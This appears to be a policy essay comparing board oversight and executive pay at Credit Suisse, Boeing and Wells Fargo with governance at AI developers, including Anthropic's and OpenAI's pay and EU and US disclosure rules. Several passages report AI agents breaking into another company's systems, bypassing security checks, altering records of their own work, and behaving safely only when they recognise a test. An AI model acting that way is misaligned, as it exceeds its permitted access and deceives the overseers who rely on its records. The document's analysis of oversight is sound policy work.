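Archegos was a private firm that invested the money of one man, Bill Hwang. Credit Suisse sold it contracts that paid out when certain shares rose and required it to pay the bank when they fell. The bank held collateral in case Archegos couldn't pay. Credit Suisse earned about $16 million from Archegos in 2020. In March 2021 the shares fell, Archegos defaulted, and the bank lost $5.5 billion.

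Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) describes how the bank measured the danger posed by its client Archegos but did very little about it. A committee of the bank's directors had hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. In 2020, the bank's estimate of what it could lose if Archegos defaulted reached ten times the permitted limit. A committee that monitored risky clients discussed Archegos that September and again on 8 March 2021, less than three weeks before the default, but did not force it to cut its positions. In the days before the collapse, the bank returned $2.4 billion of collateral to Archegos, according to Bloomberg.

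Warnings about Archegos stopped several levels below Credit Suisse's directors, so the directors had no decision to make. Hetzner (2021) reported that senior managers didn't know how much was at stake until Archegos collapsed, so they had nothing to pass on. The business that dealt with Archegos had two heads, and Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse’s Archegos disaster* notes that each believed the other was running it. The unit's risk manager had come from sales, and staff feared losing Archegos as a client if they demanded more collateral.

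*Risk* magazine's *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess* identified a possible gap in the Paul, Weiss report. American rules required the board or chief executive of the units that held these trades to review a risk report every quarter. The Paul, Weiss report doesn't mention this requirement, so readers can't tell who reviewed the quarterly reports or what they contained. The chief executive of those units was also finance director of the whole bank and sat on a committee that was supposed to pass such information upwards. If someone reviewed the reports, the warnings got much closer to the board than the main account suggests.

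### Boeing before and after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one operated by Lion Air in October 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee safety. In September 2021, the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed most of the case against them to proceed (*In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, 2021).

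According to the complaint, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before the first crash, and no regular time to discuss it. Its audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. Managers sometimes mentioned safety, but directors had no system for getting bad news that managers didn't want to share. According to JD Supra, the shareholders also accused the board of concentrating on rapid production.

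After the Lion Air crash, Boeing's directors knew that the aircraft was new and that the press was asking about its flight-control software. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, who also chaired the board, assured them that the plane was safe. They first discussed the crash together more than three weeks after it happened, on an optional call. In February 2019 they decided to postpone their own investigation, and a second plane crashed the following month.

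The law firm Kramer Levin points out that the judge had to assume at this stage that the shareholders' allegations were true, so the ruling did not find the directors liable. But the shareholders had obtained Boeing's board papers before they sued, and the court inferred that anything helpful to the directors that was missing from those papers did not exist, according to Weil (2021). If a director asks about safety and there is no record of it, a court may therefore infer that the director never asked.

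The directors settled for $237.5 million before trial. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing, because the shareholders had sued on its behalf. The victims' families had to bring their own claims. Boeing also agreed to add a director with expertise in a field such as aviation or product safety.

Boeing's board had already created an aerospace safety committee, which it lacked in 2018, in August 2019. Even so, in January 2024 a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had refitted the panel without four bolts, a basic manufacturing error that went undetected. The committee may have prevented other accidents, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

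### Would AI developers fail in the same ways?

**Filtered information.** In all three companies, somebody below the board knew more than the directors did. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts, which suggests that AI developers have the same problem. A board could protect itself by asking for a few raw counts that managers can't redefine, such as how many times AI agents bypassed a security check last month, and having internal auditors verify them. The number of dismissals would have helped Wells Fargo's directors much more than another presentation about progress.

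Knowledgeable directors are hard to find in AI. Most people who understand how to train a frontier model work or have worked for a developer, or own shares in one. Banks and aircraft makers can recruit from a large pool of retired regulators and engineers built up over decades. OpenAI's safety committee includes technical experts, but Anthropic's apparently does not. Expertise also carries a risk. Directors with a background in finance did not protect banks in the financial crisis and may have shared the industry's assumptions. A former AI researcher may likewise accept a common training method that an outsider would question.

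A risk committee that meets quarterly can probably follow a loan portfolio, which changes slowly, but quarterly meetings are clearly less suited to overseeing AI training. Between two meetings, a developer may finish the training run that caused a problem and begin using the model. AI developers' boards therefore need rules that take effect between meetings, such as a threshold above which staff must stop a run and call the committee chair.

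**Dependence on the chief executive.** Stumpf and Muilenburg both chaired the boards that were supposed to supervise them. Zuckerberg also chairs Meta's board, and Anthropic's chair is the chief executive's sister. OpenAI has a separate chair. If Aebi and colleagues are right about reporting lines, a developer's risk officer should answer to the board. That could also give an officer like Anthropic's some of the protection missing from the company's policy.

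Wells Fargo's directors needed to examine the bank's sales goals. An AI developer's directors need to examine both the targets set for staff, such as OpenAI's reported goal for daily users, and the reward signal used to train its models. The reward signal may be more dangerous because training can build the same bad behaviour into every copy of a model, whereas many Wells Fargo branch employees never opened a false account. American banking rules, as reproduced by LegalFix, require a large bank's risk framework to connect its controls with managers' goals and pay.

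Developers also have no loss history. Ellul and Yerramilli could estimate tail risk because a bank's share price gives about 250 observations a year. Lenders also know roughly how many borrowers default in a recession. Anthropic's shares have traded only since November 2026, and nobody has a long record of accidents caused by AI agents. Even a long record of share prices might miss harm to people outside the company, which matters most here. A bank's collapse hurts both its shareholders and the public, so lower tail risk is probably good for both. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt a company other than OpenAI, whose investors may have lost very little.

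In some ways, though, an AI developer is easier to oversee than a bank with thousands of branches. Nobody at Wells Fargo recorded what each branch manager told staff about the targets. A developer can keep the reward formula, the date of every change to it, and a transcript of what the model did in training. OpenAI used such records to look for the origins of the Hugging Face incident in earlier training. Developers can also run experiments, such as training two small models that differ only in one reward signal, whereas a bank can't rerun a year with different sales goals.

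Records do not help if nobody acts on them, as the limit breaches at Credit Suisse showed. They can also be incomplete or wrong, especially if agents tamper with them, as some tried to do in the Hugging Face incident.

The other advantage is that developers make only a few very large decisions. Credit Suisse's directors could not have examined every client, and Archegos's revenue made it look unimportant. A developer starts few frontier pretraining runs, each expensive enough to need senior management's approval anyway. A board could examine each one in detail, ask what the model will be rewarded for, and set conditions before the developer spends the money. It could not do the same for the hundreds of small changes to reward formulas that follow, so it would have to rely on auditors to check a sample of them.

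## Can pay be made to reflect safety?

Auditors can check a sample of changes to reward formulas, but the people who write the formulas will still respond to whatever the company pays them for. Boards set senior executives' pay, so directors can change it even if they don't understand how to train a model. Reformers usually suggest deferral (paying a bonus years after the work) and clawback (taking it back after misconduct or a loss). Both are weak when the loss falls on people outside the company.

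### A bonus for releasing on time

Suppose a manager decides when to release a new model, and gets a $1 million bonus if she releases it by December. If she does, there is a 2% chance that the model will do $500 million of damage to outsiders within three years. A three-month delay would let engineers remove the danger, but she would lose the bonus. The table shows what she can expect from releasing in December, ignoring interest.

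| How the company pays | No serious harm (98%) | Serious harm (2%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately, with no conditions | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| After three years, with no conditions | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| After three years, unless there is serious harm | $1,000,000 | $0 | $980,000 |
| Immediately, with a clawback that recovers everything | $1,000,000 | $0 | $980,000 |
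| Immediately, with a clawback that recovers 60% | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $988,000 |

Deferring pay does not by itself change the recipient's decision, because she still gets the money in the end. It helps only if the company can cancel the payment when something goes wrong.

If B is the bonus, p the chance of harm and R the amount the company recovers, her expected payoff is

B − p × R

A clawback can't take more than the bonus, so R is at most B, and her expected payoff is at least B × (1 − p). With these numbers, that is $980,000. The release imposes an expected cost of 2% × $500 million = $10 million on outsiders, and a full clawback makes her bear an expected $20,000 of it, or 0.2%. Even if the chance of harm were 50%, she would expect $500,000 from releasing and nothing from waiting. A larger bonus doesn't help, because it increases her gain from releasing along with the amount she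 could lose.

The company would do better to change what she gets for waiting. If it paid the same $1 million after a justified delay, the clawback would give her a reason to make the safer choice, because waiting would be worth $1 million to her and releasing in December $980,000. If it paid $900,000 after a delay, she would still do better by releasing in December. A clawback therefore affects this decision only when the company pays nearly as much for a careful delay as for releasing on time.

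Real managers also care about their reputations, the law and not hurting people, so many would delay anyway. But a bonus like this one pays them to ignore those concerns.

Clawbacks are also hard to carry out, because former managers may have spent the money or may go to court. Wells Fargo's board took back or cancelled about $69 million of John Stumpf's pay and $67 million of Carrie Tolstedt's. Most of it was unvested shares (shares they had not yet earned the right to keep) and unexercised options, which are much easier to cancel than cash is to recover. The board acted only after the scandal became public.

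### Why options reward risk more than shares do

An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. Suppose a company's shares trade at $80 and an executive holds 100,000 options to buy at $80. A cautious plan would certainly raise the share price to $85. A risky plan has an even chance of taking it to $120 or $40, an average of $80. Shareholders should prefer the cautious plan. The executive would make 100,000 × $5 = $500,000 from it, but the risky plan would give her an even chance of $4 million or nothing, an average of $2 million. She doesn't share in the fall to $40 because she won't use the options.

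This effect fades when the purchase price is far below the market price. An executive who could buy at $1.30 would gain $83.70 a share from the cautious plan and an average of $78.70 from the risky one, so she would want the same plan as the shareholders.

Shares have a similar weakness on a larger scale, because their price can't fall below zero. If a model did more damage than its developer could pay for, shareholders would lose only the value of their shares, and outsiders would bear the rest.

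### Did shares make bankers careful?

Before the 2008 crisis, many reformers wanted executives to own more shares so that they would act in shareholders' interests. *Regulating Bankers' Pay* (Bebchuk and Spamann, 2010) argued that in banking, aligning executives with shareholders was part of the problem, because a bank borrows most of the money it puts at risk.

A hypothetical bank has assets of $100 billion and debts of $95 billion, so its shares are worth $5 billion. It can place a bet with an even chance of gaining $8 billion or losing $12 billion, an average loss of $2 billion. The shares would end up worth either $13 billion or nothing, an average of $6.5 billion, so shareholders gain on average and an executive paid in shares has a reason to take the bet. The lenders, or the taxpayers who rescue them, would have an even chance of losing $7 billion.

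Bebchuk and Spamann proposed tying pay to a wider set of a bank's securities, including bonds and preferred shares as well as ordinary shares. An executive with a 1% interest in both the shares and the debts of the invented bank would lose $20 million on average from the bet, and so would turn it down.

The proposal to pay managers partly in their company's bonds works because lenders' losses lower the price of those bonds. Hugging Face held no security whose price would have fallen when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, so paying OpenAI's managers partly in OpenAI's bonds would hardly have made them more careful about other companies' servers. To apply the same idea to outsiders, a developer would have to tie managers' pay to the harm in their contracts, for example by cutting their bonuses whenever its agents break into another company's systems, whatever happens to the share price.

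In *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) tested whether shareholder-friendly pay had protected banks. Banks whose chief executives had interests closer to those of shareholders did no better in the crisis, and there was some evidence that they did worse. Banks that paid more in options or cash bonuses did not do worse, which counts against the popular view that bonuses caused the crisis. Chief executives had also kept their shares and lost enormous sums, which Fahlenbrach and Stulz took as a sign that the executives had not seen the crisis coming.

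Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) replied to that kind of argument in *The Wages of Failure*. They calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. Executives who lost a fortune in 2008 could still have come out well ahead over the decade. Their losses that year are therefore poor evidence that their pay had made them careful, though their earlier gains don't prove that they gambled knowingly.

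Neither side's evidence suggests that giving managers more shares protects the public. If the managers knew about the danger, they had already collected much of their reward, and if they didn't know, no pay scheme could have made them respond to it.

### Rules for bankers' bonuses

In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, endorsed its predecessor's principles for pay at large financial companies and added detailed standards. Under the principles, pay should reflect every type of risk, and its timing should match how long risks take to appear. Under the standards, companies should defer 40 to 60% of senior staff's variable pay, and more for the most senior, for at least three years. At least half of variable pay should be in shares or similar instruments, which still ties bankers to shareholders in the way that Bebchuk and Spamann criticised.

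American regulators never finalized their own version. Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required six agencies to ban, within nine months, bonus schemes that encourage inappropriate risks at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. The agencies published a draft in 2011 and a stricter one in 2016. The second would have made senior executives at the largest institutions wait four years for 60% of their annual bonuses and risk clawback for another seven. Some of the agencies revived the 2016 text in May 2024, but the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission didn't join them. In March 2025, under a new administration, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew its support.

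Britain has moved from strict rules towards looser ones. Its regulators introduced a seven-year clawback in 2015. In October 2023 they abolished a cap inherited from the European Union, which had limited bonuses to one year's salary, or two with shareholders' approval. Banks had responded to the cap by raising salaries, which they can't cancel after a loss, so there was a reasonable case for abolishing it on safety grounds as well as to attract bankers. In October 2025 the regulators cut the deferral period for the most senior bankers' bonuses by about half, to four years, and allowed the first payments after one year instead of three. They presented this mainly as a way to make Britain more competitive.

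Longer deferral isn't always safer. In their theoretical paper *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp found that moderate requirements can lead managers to take more care, but very strict ones backfire because a bank forced to pay inefficiently may choose to give its managers weaker incentives. For AI, the right deferral period also depends on how soon harm becomes visible. A break-in by an agent may be discovered within days, but a model's gradual harm to vulnerable people might go unnoticed for years.

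### Pay for security and social goals

A company can also reward safety directly. Microsoft did this for cybersecurity after hackers linked to China got into the email accounts of senior American officials in 2023 and a government review blamed the company's poor security culture. In May 2024, Microsoft said part of its top executives' pay would depend on progress with its security plans. The following month, its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that security would determine a third of the individual-performance part of each executive's annual bonus, starting with the financial year that began in July 2024.

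That October, Microsoft disclosed that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had asked the board to reduce his cash bonus because of the security failures. He received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. This cut was larger than any the new rule could have produced had it already applied. Security would have determined at most a third of the bonus, or about $3.6 million, and less in practice because it counts toward only one part of the bonus. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79.1 million, mostly in shares, and in October 2025 Microsoft reported that it had risen again, to $96.5 million.

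In 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9, Boeing raised the weight of safety and quality to 60% of the annual bonus score in its airliner business.

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) criticised schemes of this kind in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*. Just over half of the 100 large American companies they studied used environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals in setting the chief executive's pay. One of their objections, which follows from the multitask model described earlier, is that companies reward a few measurable items, such as the composition of the workforce, and may neglect other things that matter more to the people affected. They also found that companies disclosed so little about targets and scoring that outsiders usually couldn't tell whether a goal was demanding or just an excuse to pay the chief executive more.

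Other studies have found better results. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) reported that companies reduced emissions and did more for groups other than shareholders after they added social criteria to executive pay. In an international sample, Cohen, Kadach and colleagues (2023) found that adopting ESG pay was associated with better results on some of the relevant measures, but not with better financial performance. These studies have the same problem as the studies of bank risk officers, because a company that has already decided to cut emissions is more likely to put emissions in its bonus plan.

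The dispute is partly about whether companies can fix the pay schemes. A board can address the complaint about secrecy by publishing the target, its weight and the result. The complaint that the measures are too narrow is much harder to address, because nobody yet knows which measurements would capture most of the danger from AI.

### Pay at Anthropic

The fullest public record of pay at a frontier developer is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company listed its shares. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* summarises it. Dario Amodei received $17.96 million for 2025 and Daniela Amodei $16.41 million, mostly in shares and options that they earn over time. The stated aims are to retain the company's leaders and align their incentives with long-term shareholder value. The awards also required regulators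 to declare the listing documents effective, which the company calls a performance condition. None of the press accounts of the prospectus describes a condition tied to safety.

The published totals understate how much the share price matters to the founders. Financial Express reports that about 5.06 million shares vested for each of the Amodeis in 2025, valued at $12 million in total. At the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November 2026, that many shares were worth about $443 million.

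Daniela Amodei's whole stake, including some options and unvested awards, was about 241 million shares at the end of September, according to Financial Express. A 1% rise in the share price makes her roughly $212 million richer on paper, more than 150 times her annual salary of $1.38 million. Even if a compensation committee tied her entire salary to safety, a share price movement of less than 0.01% would outweigh it. For founders with stakes this large, pay design can do very little, and the board has to rely on its power to refuse a release.

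If the founders keep their pledge to give away 80% of their equity, their personal interest in the share price will be much smaller. The 1% rise would leave Daniela Amodei about $42 million richer instead of $212 million, and she would still own more than $4 billion of shares. But the prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and the founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

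The size of the gift also depends on the share price. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, used the last private price, while the Associated Press valued the pledge at $112 billion using the listing price. A founder who wants to do as much good as possible with the money has a reason to want a higher share price, so the pledge weakens the selfish motive for risk but may replace it with an altruistic one.

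The same is true of staff. About half take part in a donation programme in which the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*, Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good in one way or another. Its Public Benefit Fund may receive another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. These donations could help charities a great deal, but none of the reported terms makes the amount depend on whether Anthropic's models have harmed anyone.

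Anthropic staff have been able to sell some of their shares fairly early. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes a 2025 buyback that let people with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million each. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of public trading, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Most holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, and founders up to 365 days. These lockups delay payment as a deferred bonus does, but they are much shorter than the deferral periods for senior bankers. They can end early once the company has reported certain financial results, and a safety failure doesn't extend them.

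Fortune (2026) reported base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for one grade of senior engineer. An engineer who also has valuable shares can probably afford to resign over a safety dispute, but would lose any shares that hadn't vested. The chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, has better protection. Some of his equity vests early if the company dismisses him without cause, or if he leaves for what his contract defines as good reason. Such a clause could help an executive who objects to a release. It could also reward one who leaves before anyone discovers a problem, unless the company can treat a serious safety failure as cause for dismissal.

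As a company listed on Nasdaq, Anthropic must have a clawback policy. The rule covers only pay that depends on financial results or the share price, and it applies only when the company has to correct its accounts. It wouldn't cover shares that vest with time, and a model breaking into a hospital's systems wouldn't trigger it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and Musk's awards

OpenAI has published much less about its pay. Its employees also hold equity, and in October 2025 current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of it to investors at a $500 billion valuation. Sam Altman received no stake in the restructuring that month. He therefore has less to gain directly from a higher share price than the other founders who run AI developers, though a chief executive can also want growth for power or reputation.

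OpenAI's best-known clawback clause applied to departing employees who refused to promise not to criticise the company, not to staff whose models caused harm. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it and not to reveal that the agreements existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never actually taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company dropped the clause and released former staff from the agreements.

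The threat probably worked even though OpenAI never carried it out, because most people will stay quiet if complaining could lose them a fortune. Any board that wants a clawback for safety failures should therefore define the triggers narrowly and rule out using it against people who report problems.

Elon Musk will receive extra shares in SpaceX, which now owns xAI, if SpaceX reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and puts a million people on Mars, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*. SpaceX's value would have to more than quadruple from about $1.77 trillion at its listing price in June 2026. The award pays nothing below the target and takes nothing from him if the company's value falls, so it works like an option with a very high purchase price. Tesla's shareholders approved another award for him in November 2025, which pays out in stages up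 to a market value of $8.5 trillion, with further goals for profits and for sales of cars, robots and driverless taxis. Neither award has a reported condition about the safety of xAI's models.

Microsoft's security measure appears to be the closest thing to safety-related pay that any large AI developer discloses. It covers the protection of Microsoft's own systems and customers, but not whether its models deceive users or attack other companies. No frontier developer appears to publish a scheme in which executives' pay depends on how safely its models behave. Some may use such criteria privately, for instance in individual performance reviews.

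In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, adopted a broader criterion, telling employees that their bonuses would depend partly on progress with major social issues facing the internet and the company. Even so, in 2026 it paid to settle claims about children's safety. Outsiders can't tell whether the criterion changed anyone's behaviour, because the company never published enough about how it scored that progress.

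### What two committees could review together

Under the Financial Stability Board's standards, a bank's pay committee must work closely with its risk committee. This should be easy at Anthropic, because Vas Narasimhan, one of the two members of its safety and risk committee, also chairs its pay committee, according to Financial Express. At OpenAI, the two committees belong to different boards, so they would need a formal joint meeting.

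Compensation committees normally see bonus targets without the reward formulas, and a safety committee may see the opposite. Together they could ask for:

- **Numbers that appear in both places.** Management could list every bonus measure alongside any reward signal that uses the same or similar data, such as the completion rate in the earlier example of the coding agent. Engineers whose bonus depends on such a number have no financial reason to question it.
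- **The cost of a delay to each person.** If a three-month delay would cost the head of product $400,000 and the head of testing nothing, directors should give less weight to the head of product's view that the model is ready. If it would cost both of them $400,000, the directors have no disinterested witness.
- **A calendar of vesting dates, share sales and planned releases.** Many Anthropic employees will be able to sell most of their shares in spring 2027. Directors might look more carefully at a launch scheduled just before such a date, even though the timing may be a coincidence.
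- **The rules for cancelling pay.** The safety committee could define the incidents that trigger a review, and the compensation committee could decide how much to withhold. Neither decision should belong to executives whose own bonuses are at stake.

The directors have incentives of their own. From 2027, Anthropic's outside directors will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in shares, so about three-quarters of their basic pay will depend on the share price. The chair of the Long-Term Benefit Trust gets a fixed fee. A company could likewise keep its safety committee members' pay independent of the share price by paying them in cash.

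### How people game a safety target

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010 and killed 11 people, nine of them its own employees. The company's bonus plan measured safety by the rate of recorded incidents and their potential severity. Transocean told shareholders that 2010 was the best year in its history on those measures, and it paid its executives safety bonuses. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families. The company could report this result without falsifying anything because the measures mostly counted frequent, smaller accidents, so one catastrophe barely changed them.

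AI developers would face the same problem if they paid for a low rate of some common, minor failure. They would also face deliberate gaming. Suppose a team gets a bonus if its agent bypasses security checks in fewer than 1% of tests. The agent does so in 2% of difficult tests and 0.2% of easy ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 1.1% and the team misses its target. If the team makes 90% of the tests easy, the rate falls to 0.38% and it collects the bonus, although the agent hasn't changed.

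Worse, the team might train the agent on tasks that closely resemble the tests. The staff incentive would then have created a new reward signal for the agent, which might learn to respect security checks only when it recognises a test. Targets based on reported incidents can also discourage reporting, because a manager whose bonus falls with each report has a reason to record a break-in as a configuration error.

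A board can make safety tests harder to game by having people without a stake in the bonus choose them, and by keeping some of them secret until the end of the year. It can pay staff for finding and reporting problems, though a large reward for each report will produce many trivial reports. It can also make safety a condition for receiving any bonus, so that growth cannot make up for a serious failure. That condition gives the team an even stronger reason to hide a failure, so internal auditors would have to check the incident records before the company pays.

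Directors could instead judge safety as a whole after the year ends, so that staff have no fixed number to aim at. But this brings back the secrecy that Bebchuk and Tallarita complained about, which would let a friendly committee conclude that any year went well. The company could partly answer that complaint by publishing the tests, the results and the committee's reasons after the decision, and it could then write new tests for the following year.

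## What must developers disclose about objectives, incentives and oversight?

Companies that publish their safety tests or their pay committee's reasons usually do so voluntarily. Compulsory disclosure varies by recipient. European officials can demand an account of how a developer trained its model, investors in listed companies learn what top executives earn, and the public mostly gets summaries. None of the rules routinely gives the same reader both the reward signals used to train a model and the bonuses paid to the developer's staff.

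### What a model is designed to optimise for

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making a company disclose its training objective. A company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation covering at least the items in Annex XI. The documentation must describe the design of the training process, including the key choices, the reasons for them and "what the model is designed to optimise for". It must also cover the model's architecture, data, computing power and energy use. Developers of the most capable models, which the act classes as posing systemic risk, must also describe their evaluations and any adversarial testing, alignment and fine-tuning.

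A developer could answer the question about optimisation by mentioning only next-token prediction, but an official would learn nothing from that about how this particular model behaves. Annex XI also calls for "the relevance of the different parameters", but in machine learning "parameters" normally means the numbers inside the model, not the weights in a reward formula. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act, includes a form with a recommended length of about 400 words for the training process. The company with the invented coding agent could truthfully write that it rewarded the agent for finishing tasks, for quality and for respecting security checks, without disclosing that bypassing a check earned more reward than asking permission.

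The public has no right to see the document. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. National authorities may also ask for it, and officials must keep it confidential. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter list of facts, without the item on optimisation. The developer's directors don't need a law to see the document, because management has to write it anyway and a board committee can ask for a copy with the reward formula attached.

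Companies that sign the code voluntarily commit to disclosing some of this information. Its transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) covers the part of Annex XI that applies to all general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten further commitments on safety and security for the riskiest models. Signatories must normally send the AI Office a report by the time they release such a model. The report describes the training method in general terms, how it differs from the method used for their other models, and how they want the model to behave. It also explains why they consider the risks acceptable and how they decided to proceed.

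A description of a model's intended behaviour doesn't show what its training rewards. In April 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, while the new thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o's training probably encouraged it. An official with descriptions of both the intended behaviour and the reward could have spotted the conflict, but the code asks for a detailed account only of the intended behaviour.

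### Responsibility and incentives in the European code

The safety chapter also covers the people who manage risk. It requires signatories to assign clear responsibilities, and presumes that a company has done so if it meets four conditions:

- A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees the management of systemic risk.
- Executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates.
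- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and does not run research or products.
- Somebody such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the controls are adequate.

This is close to the three lines model. A company can comply another way, but would then have to justify the arrangement. A risk officer who also helped to lead research, as at Anthropic in 2024, would not meet the third condition. The chapter also tells boards to oversee whether risk teams have enough people, money, information and computing power, which a safety team needs to test a frontier model.

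The code is much weaker on staff incentives. Signatories must promote a "healthy risk culture", and one of the code's seven examples is giving staff involved in assessing and reducing systemic risk incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment. The code suggests giving the head of product formal responsibility for risk, so the example may cover that person, and a large bonus for launching by December could count against the company. An engineer who adjusts reward formulas to make a product more popular might not be covered. The chapter does not require a company to send its bonus plan to the AI Office.

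Signatories must give the AI Office their complete safety framework, including who is responsible for what, within five business days of approving it. They need to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information. Outsiders therefore depend on the company's judgement of what they need to know.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta and Nvidia are not on the list. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign because it thought the code restricted innovation. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, including Annex XI, but has to demonstrate its compliance in its own way.

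### What the Commission can do about it

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 3% is based on the previous year's turnover. According to Newmoney.gr, Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its largest possible fine was therefore about $138 million in 2026 and will be at least $1 billion in 2027.

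The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data. As Mondaq describes them, neither group covered reward signals or staff pay.

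In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that formal investigations could begin in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information and was assessing the answers.

Any investigation will have to settle whether the act covers a model that isn't on the market yet. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it doesn't. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, a developer could test a dangerous model with no duties under the act until that happened. Companies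 that signed the code have also accepted duties that apply before release.

Signatories also promise to report serious incidents within days of learning that their model was involved. They have two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. In the first report, they identify the victims and the chain of events. In a later one, they must analyse the root cause, including the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. The code doesn't specifically require them to say whether training rewarded the behaviour, but an honest analysis of the Hugging Face incident would have had to discuss that.

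### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, focuses more on public disclosure. It applies to developers that have used, or begun using, more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Most of its duties fall on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, responds to incidents, uses outside assessors and manages the risk that a model it uses internally will evade oversight. It must also describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure staff carry all this out. The law doesn't specify what those practices should be, so a company could satisfy that clause by truthfully describing either a powerful board committee or a single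 compliance manager.

A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and say how much outsiders were involved in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require anyone to disclose training objectives or bonuses.

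METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how one document could draw on both the European code and the Californian law. A single document saves companies work, and may give Californians more information about responsibilities inside a company than their own law requires.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control or theft of model weights that causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so it probably fell outside those categories. A further category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it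 and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's agents altered records of their own work. A regulator could argue that this category applied, but OpenAI could reply that the alterations were small.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. At its 2026 rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in that much in about 12 minutes. The publicity from a violation might cost a developer more than the fine.

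New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to the Californian law, with similar thresholds and a similar duty to publish and follow a framework. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, a stricter deadline than California's. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office to oversee large developers within the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long examined how banks manage risk.

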